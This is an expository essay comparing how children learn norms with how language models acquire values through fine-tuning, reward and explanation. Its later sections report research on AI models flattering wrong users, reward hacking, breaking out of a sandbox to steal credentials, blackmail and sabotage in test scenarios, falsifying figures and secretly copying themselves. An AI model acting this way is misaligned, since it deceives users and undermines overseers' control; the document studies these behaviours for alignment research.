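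Much of the evidence fits this theory but is only correlational. In a study of guilt, Kochanska and colleagues found that children whose mothers relied more on power assertion showed less guilt, and that children who showed more guilt broke fewer rules at 56 months. Fearful children also showed more guilt, so temperament is part of the explanation. In the clean-up and forbidden-toy study, children of more forceful mothers tended to behave worse when alone, but this link largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how the children had complied.

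Forceful parenting may be a response to disobedience as well as a cause of it, and it is difficult to tell which. A mother whose toddler eagerly puts toys away has little reason to use force, while one whose toddler ignores her may try giving reasons first and then lose patience.

Herbert, Kim and Kochanska note in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* that researchers agree severe, harsh parental control is harmful, but that findings on the milder forms most parents use are inconsistent. They argue that the outcome depends partly on how the child sees the parent. A child who thinks her father is generally fair may accept a firm "no" that another child would resent.

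Experiments can show what causes what, but most measure obedience while the parent is present. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 randomised studies that each changed a specific thing parents did. Putting children in "time-out" after they disobeyed greatly increased observed compliance (*d* = 1.72, where 0.8 counts as large), and briefly ignoring them increased it somewhat (*d* = 0.36). Praise did not reliably increase compliance. Researchers had tested four techniques in more than one of these trials, and giving reasons was not one of them.

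A child who obeys to avoid another time-out may be showing only situational compliance, so these results don't conflict with Hoffman's theory. They show that the best way to get a child to obey now may not work best later, when nobody is there to put her in time-out.

There is some experimental evidence that giving children reasons works, such as the effect of appeals to empathy on anonymous donations in the 1979 study of preaching. But the adults in that study were talking to children who had done nothing wrong, whereas Hoffman's theory is mainly about discipline.

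Infants may already respond to what a prohibition is about. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that infants immediately obeyed 59% of the time when their mothers told them not to harm someone, compared with 46% for prohibitions about practical matters and 42% for those about their own safety. The difference remained when the researchers left out cases in which the mother physically intervened. The infants may have been reacting to the other person's distress or to the mother's tone.

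### Generosity in front of an audience

Children tend to copy more of an adult's unnecessary steps when that adult stays in the room, and five-year-olds are more generous when the recipient can see what they are doing. In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (2012), Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues paired 32 five-year-olds with classmates. Each child repeatedly chose whether the classmate would get one sticker or four, but received the same number herself either way. The researchers varied whether the containers were transparent and whether a screen hid the child and the options from the classmate.

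| | Transparent containers | Opaque containers |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate could see the child | Gave four stickers 67% of the time | 30% |
| Screen in the way | 30% | 14% |

If the children hadn't cared how many stickers their classmates got, they would have given four about half the time. They gave four much less often unless the classmate could see everything, which suggests they wanted the classmate to have fewer. Leimgruber and colleagues suggest that the children may have seen the task as a competition, because the experimenters called it a game and told them that each sticker was worth a point towards a prize.

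The children were still stingy when they could see the classmate and only the contents of the containers were hidden, so they don't seem to have given more out of sympathy at seeing a classmate or to avoid seeing a disappointed face. They weren't just trying to please adults either, because the experimenter who showed them the stickers knew what they were choosing in every condition.

Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello reported in 2012 that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching than when they were alone. Chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not another chimpanzee was watching. In 2013, Engelmann and colleagues reported that five-year-olds shared more when the child watching could later return the favour or belonged to their own group. This suggests that they cared what particular people thought of them and were not just being reminded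 of the rule, which any onlooker could have done.

These five-year-olds behaved strategically at an age when children show little sign of suspecting that others give for show. They may respond to an audience without being able to explain why, as adults sometimes do.

Younger children seem to help even without an audience. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not anyone watches or thanks them. Warneken (2015) describes an experiment that measured how wide two-year-olds' pupils grew while an adult struggled to reach something. The children relaxed when the adult got help, whether from them or from somebody else, which suggests they didn't mainly want credit. But picking up a pen is easier than giving up an advantage over a classmate, so the difference between toddlers and five-year-olds may be due as much to the task as to age.

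An audience affects only some of what older children do. In *Motivations for children's third party punishment*, Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021) found that children punished players who broke the rules of a game just as severely with an audience as without one.

### Can a child hold a rule and still need an audience?

A child who shares only when someone is watching may still believe in sharing but need the extra push of approval. Suppose a child shares whenever her reasons for sharing outweigh what she gives up, and keeping her stickers is worth 5 to her. If following the rule is worth 3 and an onlooker's approval is worth another 3, she will share when someone is watching and keep the stickers when alone. A child who values approval just as much but doesn't care about the rule will keep them in both cases, so in this example the child whose behaviour changes with the audience is the one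 who holds the rule.

A child who cares only about approval would also share in company and keep everything in private if approval were worth 6 to her. Researchers could tell the two children apart by letting them choose in private and reducing the value of what they have to give up. If the stickers were worth only 2, only the child who holds the rule would share them.

The sticker experiment with classmates comes close to this test, because a child who was getting four stickers could also give her classmate four without losing any of her own. Children did this 72% of the time when the classmate could see everything, but only 13% of the time when both the screen and the opaque containers were in place. That is stronger evidence against a commitment to equal sharing than the selfishness of the children in Boston, who had to give up stickers to follow the rule. But these children may have seen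 the situation as a contest, in which sharing equally meant giving up their lead. People don't usually think it's wrong to try to win a contest, so a child who believes in sharing could have thought the rule didn't apply.

An audience can also affect behaviour by giving a child information about the rule. A watching teacher may remind her of a rule she had forgotten, or show her that it also applies during this activity. She would then behave better when watched because she knew more about what she ought to do, even if she didn't care about making a good impression.

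## Does fine-tuning teach a language model a rule or a behaviour?

Developers fine-tune a language model by showing it good responses or by rewarding responses it produces, much as parents show children what to do or praise them for doing it. Most ways children learn norms have some counterpart in this training. A counterpart may involve the same computation as in a child, reach a similar result in a different way, or be only a metaphor.

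### Two rules for the same examples

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to minimise a quantity called the loss, which adds up over the demonstrated prompts *xᵢ* and responses *yᵢ*:

L(*θ*) = −Σ log P_*θ*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

P_*θ*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*, so the loss falls as the demonstrated responses become more probable. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe moral training in the same terms. For example, the prompt might describe reminding a coworker who crashed into your car to pay for the repair, and the response might be the verdict "You should."

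The formula has no term for the rule behind a response. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, provide an example of why this matters. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The demonstrated response praises the user, says the answer is correct and works through the problem. The user is right in every training example, so at least two rules fit:

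| Rule | User is right (every training example) | User is wrong (never in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agree if the user's answer is correct | Agrees | Corrects the user |

A model can give the demonstrated responses the same probability, and so have the same loss, whichever of the two rules it follows. By Bayes' rule, more examples of this kind leave the odds between the rules unchanged, just as seeing someone push a snail shell once needn't make a rule about snail shells more likely. What the model learns then depends on what it already tends to do and on which change training can make most easily. In this case, training had the side effect of making the model agree with users who were wrong.

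Even when a model learns the right answers, it may learn little that carries over to unfamiliar cases. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained BERT, a small, early language model, to name the moral value at stake in a situation. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both counted as matters of authority. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 in a simpler two-way version of the task, accuracy on new situations didn't improve for one collection of examples and improved only slightly for another. On a comparison task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, accuracy approached 100%.

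The researchers conclude that a model generalises moral judgements mainly to situations that resemble the training examples. The labels may be part of the problem. People could reasonably disagree that the birthday party is about authority, and a model cannot learn to predict arbitrary labels. Current models are also far larger than BERT and than the two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, that the researchers tested on other moral tasks.

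### Copying what doesn't matter

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Afterwards, the model also used Spanish and capitals to answer questions unrelated to maths.

This is the nearest thing in fine-tuning to over-imitation, but it has a different cause. A child who wants to get a toy turtle out of a box could skip the useless steps, and psychologists try to explain why she doesn't. The model is trained only to reproduce the demonstration. The loss depends on every token of the response, including those that make it Spanish, so a model that solved the problems equally well in English would have a higher loss.

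Models can also pick up a norm from what they read during a task, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it is closer than fine-tuning to the position of a child joining an unfamiliar group. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulated places such as a café or a clothes shop, laid out on a grid. Each place had an arbitrary hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. The model controlled a newcomer with errands to do among several scripted characters. Whenever anyone broke the rule, a red X appeared on them for one step. After 200 steps, the model took its last written guess at the rule into new situations.

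Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, finished its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working the rule out. The best human performance on each of 25 rules averaged 88%, which overstates how well people typically did because it leaves out everyone who did worse.

The models' guesses improved most after a model received a penalty itself, less after another character received one, and hardly at all when others complied. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly concluded that it must keep its distance from members of another group. It kept this view while other characters ignored the supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, and gave it up only after receiving a penalty itself. Three-year-olds make the opposite mistake, and will enforce an action after seeing a stranger do it once.

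Li and colleagues tested whether the models were simply imitating by giving all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced. They used the eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score. The model kept its perfect score on six of them and never named the habit as the rule, but the habit lowered its score on the other two.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other characters' actions were permitted. Its success rate on new rules of the same general type rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and its guesses still barely changed in response to what others did. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

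*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more indiscriminate copying. In the experiment, the small model Gemma-3 4B joined two other models as a newcomer to discuss difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise replied "No response." Another model studied past discussions and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. The researchers then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case.

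The better the helper was at following the rule, the more of these habits it copied. In one case, the rule required only one symbol, but the helper inferred that every message also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Versions that focused on which messages had received no reply copied somewhat fewer of the habits.

Copying everything can be a sensible precaution, as it is for a child alone with a puzzle box. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing wordy habits such as opening with a sonnet. They cite a 2016 experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer useless steps when copying had a downside. The models didn't become more selective, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell steeply. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the word limit, which leaves less room for reasoning,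 but the limit doesn't explain why the models kept copying.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than the ones that ran the discussions, and Li and colleagues added their distracting habit only to rules it had already mastered. A red X also marks a violation when it happens, while a newcomer who gets no reply has to work out which part of a long message was at fault. GPT-5.6 Sol could tell an enforced rule from an idle habit, at least for those rules, while the models in the discussions mostly copied both. But the models that faced the red X learned mainly from their own penalties, whereas three-year-olds can infer a rule just by watching, so here too the models at most reach a similar result in a different way.

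### From bad code to bad character

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

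*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

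*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in a control by Betley's team, insecure code didn't have this effect when the training examples presented it as educational, so insecure code alone can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what sort of assistant would write such code in reply to such a request. An assistant that hides a flaw in a customer's program means harm, but a helpful one might supply a flawed program for a lesson.

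Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside the model. They broke its internal activity down into about two million components and looked for those that had become more active after the harmful training. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in it.

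Training on 6,000 examples about code can teach a model something broader than a rule about code, because the examples fit a narrow rule and a broad one equally well. The same was true of the two rules about agreeing with users. Nichols and colleagues use the size principle to explain how people learn the scope of rules, and on that principle so many narrow examples should strongly favour a narrow rule. But the principle assumes that the examples are drawn from everything the rule covers, and every prompt in this training set asked for code. A generally malicious assistant would have produced the same answers as one that wrote bad code but was otherwise decent. The lack of harmful medical advice isn't evidence against either, because no prompt asked for any.

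When a narrow change and a broad change fit the training data equally well, training seems to favour the broad one because it can make that change easily. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training draws on a representation of misaligned characters that the model already has. The change is also easy to undo, since fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

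The comparison between emergent misalignment and a child's inference of a norm is mostly metaphorical. A three-year-old who sees a stranger push a snail shell infers how people ought to treat snail shells, and corrects others who treat them differently. In emergent misalignment, the model's own character changes, but the experiments give no sign that it starts holding others to a standard. A closer human parallel would be someone who is asked to play a dishonest salesman and stays in the role after work.

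Training on good values also has effects that are hard to predict. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They measured how far each model moved towards or away from 66 values when values conflicted. A model that acted on a value in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards scored 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%.

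Similarity between the descriptions of two values hardly predicted how much training on one strengthened the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a better predictor, at 0.45, although a perfect predictor of this kind could have reached 0.89. This suggests that the model didn't learn values as people describe them, so training it on one rule may do little to strengthen another that looks similar to the person writing them.

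### Marking an action as no example

The educational control suggests a way to prevent unwanted generalisation. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a model on Spanish answers written in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

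Researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to inoculate models against emergent misalignment. The models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. The same instruction also worked on a data set of answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Although these answers were harmless, training on them without the instruction had also made models misaligned.

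Wichers and colleagues found similar results in four settings, including the one with greatest common divisors. In another, they trained a model on programs that pass the one test shown in the prompt by writing in the expected result, without solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for code that "should only work on the provided test case", the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse, so making the training prompts different from later ones isn't enough.

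Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. The loss formula makes this plausible. The model calculates a token's probability *p* from a score, and one step of training on that token raises the score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after one that asks for Spanish. The increase is then proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. When the prompt already asks for Spanish, training should therefore do little to make the model answer in Spanish in general.

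Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, inoculation worked even though no instruction drew out any cheating. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but still too rare to appear in the responses. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to draw out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests before fine-tuning. Its researchers chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" as the best of ten rewordings.

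That instruction amounts to an invitation to pretend. Three-year-olds accept that a stone is soap during a game, but they don't expect anyone to treat it as soap outside the game. Comparing the inoculated response to an accident is weaker, because the response is deliberate.

All three cues can still affect an inference in the same way. A response that the user asked for, like a slip of the hand, is weak evidence of what lies behind it. Both a decent assistant and a malicious one will write insecure code if a user asks for it for a lesson. At this level of description, inoculation is closer to a child's computation than the other counterparts so far.

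The match with children is imperfect because the model never has to work out that the behaviour was requested and therefore doesn't count. The request only changes the probabilities, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the experiment with greatest common divisors, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" gave much better protection than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." Inoculated models still gave malicious answers on rare occasions, and certain prompts about writing code could bring back the wider misconduct. Three-year-olds seem to draw the boundary more reliably, since they hardly ever objected when Max built with blocks after saying he would.

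### What does reward teach?

Suppose that in reinforcement learning, a program earns a reward if it passes certain tests. A program that exploits flaws in the tests earns as much as one that solves the problem, and if the problem is very hard, exploiting the tests may be the only way to earn anything. The maths examples fit a good rule and a bad one equally well, but here the bad rule earns more reward. Learning to exploit a faulty grader in this way is called reward hacking.

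Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In one version, they described the hacks and told the models not to use them. Training still rewarded the hacks, and under most training settings all four models learned to use them despite the instruction.

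Wider misconduct was much less consistent. After the models had learned about the hacks from invented articles, one training run of the small model Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of tests, and a second run did so in 39%. Rates of other misconduct were mostly below 10%. Two of the four models also became more misaligned just from reading the articles, before any reinforcement learning, so reward wasn't the only cause. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

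*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment at Anthropic, suggests what such a model may have learned. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward this. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when it had nothing to gain from misbehaving.

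OpenAI calls such conduct reward-seeking, defined as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. This closely resembles performed compliance. Five-year-olds gave classmates more stickers when the classmates could see them, and the model's conduct also depended on who would judge it. The effects run in opposite directions because the children's audience approved of generosity, while the model's grader rewarded cheating. The causes also differ, since children may care what particular people think of them, whereas training rewarded the model for satisfying whatever graded it.

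The overjustification effect is a much weaker comparison. Children who drew for a promised reward drew less once nobody offered one, apparently because the reward had displaced their own interest in drawing. If reward had displaced the model's good conduct in the same way, the model should have behaved badly when there was no grader, but that is when it behaved best. Saying that rewards "corrupt" both children and models is therefore only a metaphor.

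Learning from reward may, at the most basic level, involve the same computation in children and language models, if Heyes is right that children tend to repeat what adults have rewarded. Researchers who think young children protest against rule-breaking because they understand norms would accept that children learn from reward, but not that this explains the protest.

### Do reasons work better than examples?

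Parents can explain a rule as well as demonstrate and enforce it, and developers have begun to explain rules to their models too. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and from which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took the values for their study. The constitution replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases.

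In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on explanations with training on conduct alone. They used fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong. For a second data set, they instructed the model to think carefully about its ethical obligations while it wrote the responses, then deleted the instruction before training. These responses also avoided wrongdoing but more often explained why.

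| Training data | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good conduct | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In its training examples, a user faces a difficult choice and the assistant only gives advice, which is quite unlike the tests. This training also needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above. Yet the resulting model did better in a broader assessment of its conduct than the models trained on situations that resembled the tests.

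The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of tests.

This can be explained without assuming that the model finds the reasons convincing. A refusal to blackmail an engineer fits many rules, including "never blackmail", "do nothing risky" and "avoid whatever this test seems to be about". When the response also says that using private information to coerce someone is wrong, that explanation is part of *y*, so the model has to make it probable too. Rules that predicted the refusal equally well no longer predict the refusal and explanation together equally well. Reasons also connect the case to others where the same words would apply.

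The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. The deleted instruction to be transparent and leave final decisions to people could have changed the responses in other ways, and rewriting the advice may have improved its content as well as its reasoning. A stricter experiment would hold the actions fixed and compare good reasons with irrelevant explanations of the same length. The researchers were also testing their own company's methods on its models.

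Teaching a model reasons may improve its behaviour even without demonstrations of good conduct in similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, none of which targeted the test situations. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they hadn't just memorised the text. The researchers don't claim that this approach would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged it.

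In Hoffman's theory of why giving children reasons works, a child may forget that a reason came from a parent. Deleting the instruction before training has a similar effect, since the model learns to produce the reasoning without being asked for it. But Hoffman's theory also depends on sympathy and guilt, and the experiments with Claude give no evidence of either, so as far as anyone knows, the training works differently.

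### Do models treat moral rules as special?

Psychologists disagree about whether the mind handles moral rules and conventions separately. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied a similar question in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of the evidence for a claim, and a third set described better and worse things without judging anybody's conduct. Five annotators checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

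The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produced the models' moral verdicts. Attention heads are parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. To measure a head's effect, the researchers copied its output from one version of a phrase into the other and recorded how much the answer changed. They then calculated what share of the total effect came from the ten most important heads in each model.

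These ten heads mattered about as much for the other norms as for moral ones, which is evidence against models having separate machinery for morality. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. In scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

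The same heads also responded when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody had done anything to judge. They seem to belong to a system that is broader than one for norms and evaluates both what people do and what happens to them.

The models could still distinguish the standards. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, they favoured the annotators' answer for 81 to 92% of prompts. The distinction also had some influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the information about which standard applied weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all.

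This arrangement looks more like Sripada and Stich's single store of norms, each with its own details, than like Turiel's separate domains. But only 22 of the 107 pairs about other norms concerned etiquette, the closest of the four to Turiel's conventions. The pairs also vary which standard an act breaks, while the moral/conventional task tests whether the act would still be judged wrong if an authority allowed it. A model could use the same heads for stealing and for bad manners and still judge that an authority can permit bad manners but not stealing. Like four-year-olds, the models can tell kinds of rule apart, but the study can't show that they do it in the same way.

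The shared heads appeared both in models that had only been pretrained and in versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning can change which conduct a model favours, but the mechanism the model uses to evaluate conduct exists before fine-tuning.

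## Do language models act on the values they state?

A language model may say that falsifying a record is wrong and then falsify one in another conversation. Researchers measure this gap between statement and action much as psychologists measure it in children. They ask a model what it values or which action is right, then give it a choice involving the same value. The results are evidence about whether the model holds the rules it states and whether its good conduct is more than a performance.

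### Questionnaires and choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with 47 American adults. Both groups completed a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then chose between four courses of action, each expressing a different value, in situations from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often respondents chose it was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

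With only ten values to compare, these figures are too imprecise to show that models are less consistent than people. They also may not measure hypocrisy. The ten models made almost identical choices, which also matched the human average almost perfectly (r = 0.99), and this suggests that the situations largely determined the answers. For example, someone who prizes adventure may still advise a stranger in debt to keep a steady job, without being a hypocrite.

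Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, studied altruism in 24 models. The models rated themselves on 15 items, and their average rating, converted to a percentage, was 77.5%. They then answered 17 two-option questions, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, and picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. For 18 of the models, the self-rating was more than five percentage points higher than the share of altruistic choices.

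Andric suggests that training may reward models for expressing kind values but not for acting on them, or that models tend to agree with flattering descriptions of themselves. A third possibility is that models have learned that altruism is good but still default to self-interest. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

The 12-point gap is also hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. The self-rating of 77.5% was converted from 5.65 on a 1-to-7 scale, and someone who gives that rating isn't claiming to donate everything 77.5% of the time. In a pilot study that offered a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. The main study framed the choices as advice to a friend, so the models had nothing of their own to give up. One altruistic option was to swim out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help, and a sensible adviser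 might reject it.

Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to act more altruistically, but the correlation of 0.36 was not statistically significant with only 24 models.

### Judging Dana and being Dana

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, avoided most of these problems by presenting the same situation in two ways. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will earn a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. Dana's job depends on the bonus. When the prompt asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3 7B favoured reporting 38 minutes. When the prompt said "You are Dana", it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

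Each scenario had a matching version without the incentive. Without the bonus and the threat to Dana's job, OLMo-3 no longer falsified the figure most of the time. These versions matter because a model may answer differently just because the prompt says "you". In this part of the study, the model also reasoned before judging but had to act without reasoning first.

OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of scenarios, compared with 10% of the twins. When it was instructed to take the wrong action, the figure was 58%. Reblitz-Richardson kept only scenarios in which the model had a stable judgement and was at least sometimes tempted into the wrong action, so the 19% is not a general rate of misconduct.

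For a fairer comparison, five models judged and acted in all 586 scenarios, giving only a letter each time. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated how much the incentive widened the gap:

E = (*p*_act − *p*_judge) − (*q*_act − *q*_judge)

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks the wrong option under pressure, and *q* is the same probability in the twin, where there is no pressure. Suppose that under pressure a model picks the wrong option 40% of the time when acting and 30% when judging, and that in the twin these figures are 25% and 20%. The gap between acting and judging is ten points under pressure and five in the twin, so E, the difference between the two gaps, is 0.05.

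| Model | Who fine-tuned it | E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Ai2 | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Ai2 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |

The most informative comparison is between Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3, which Meta and the research institute Ai2 made from the same pretrained model. Meta's model shows the gap, but Tulu 3 had no detectable gap even after its first stage of fine-tuning. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model will act on its own judgement, although the study can't show which part of the fine-tuning made the difference.

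The gaps are also small. Ordering the models to take the wrong action raised its probability by 0.50 or more, while the incentives added less than 0.03. All five models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so the results may not apply to those.

Reasoning brought the choices of the two models with a gap closer to their own judgement. Reasoning about what was at stake reduced the probability of the wrong option by about 70% in Llama 3.1 and 28% in OLMo-3, compared with restating the situation at similar length. OLMo-3 usually ran out of space before it finished reasoning. The proportional reductions were about the same in the twins, so reasoning doesn't seem to counteract incentives in particular.

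Reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its judgements but less likely to prevent harm. In another 264 scenarios, following a written approval rule would let someone who wasn't present come to harm. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the harm in 54% of them without reasoning, but in 25% with reasoning. The judgements it gave separately mostly agreed with its choices after reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned more, so reasoning isn't a general remedy for misconduct.

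### What can a questionnaire predict?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about short hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what it would do as an agent. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire, has many more possible actions and gets feedback as it acts. The software also changes how the model reasons, for instance by giving it a memory and prompting it to plan.

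In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that the company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would have to notice the replacement in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that models often change their answers when questions are trivially reworded, and that models which refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. They accept that this evidence is preliminary. The evidence shows that models behave differently as agents than as chatbots, but a questionnaire could still be useful if the models that gave the best answers also behaved best as agents.

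Chatbots' self-descriptions are a poor guide even to how they differ from one another. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models answered consistently, but their answers hardly correlated with how 151 people rated their responses to ordinary requests (the average correlation across five traits was 0.09). The people's ratings agreed reasonably well with those of other language models (0.51), so the behaviour was measurable. Self-descriptions matched the human ratings best on wordiness (0.40), though that figure is very uncertain.

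These models were not acting as agents, so agent software can't be the only reason questionnaires fail. The result supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's conclusion but suggests the problem starts earlier than their argument implies.

Questions about a specific action predict a model's conduct better than questions about broad personality traits, at least in some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models under many slightly different settings to see whether each model's conduct changed along with its answers. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about a specific action correlated with conduct at 0.40 across three tasks, about as strongly as people's intentions correlate with their actions. Answers about broad traits predicted almost nothing.

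When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty about how confident the model was, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to social pressure. The models' answers about social pressure stayed fairly stable, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Only two of the 11 models stayed consistent overall between conversations.

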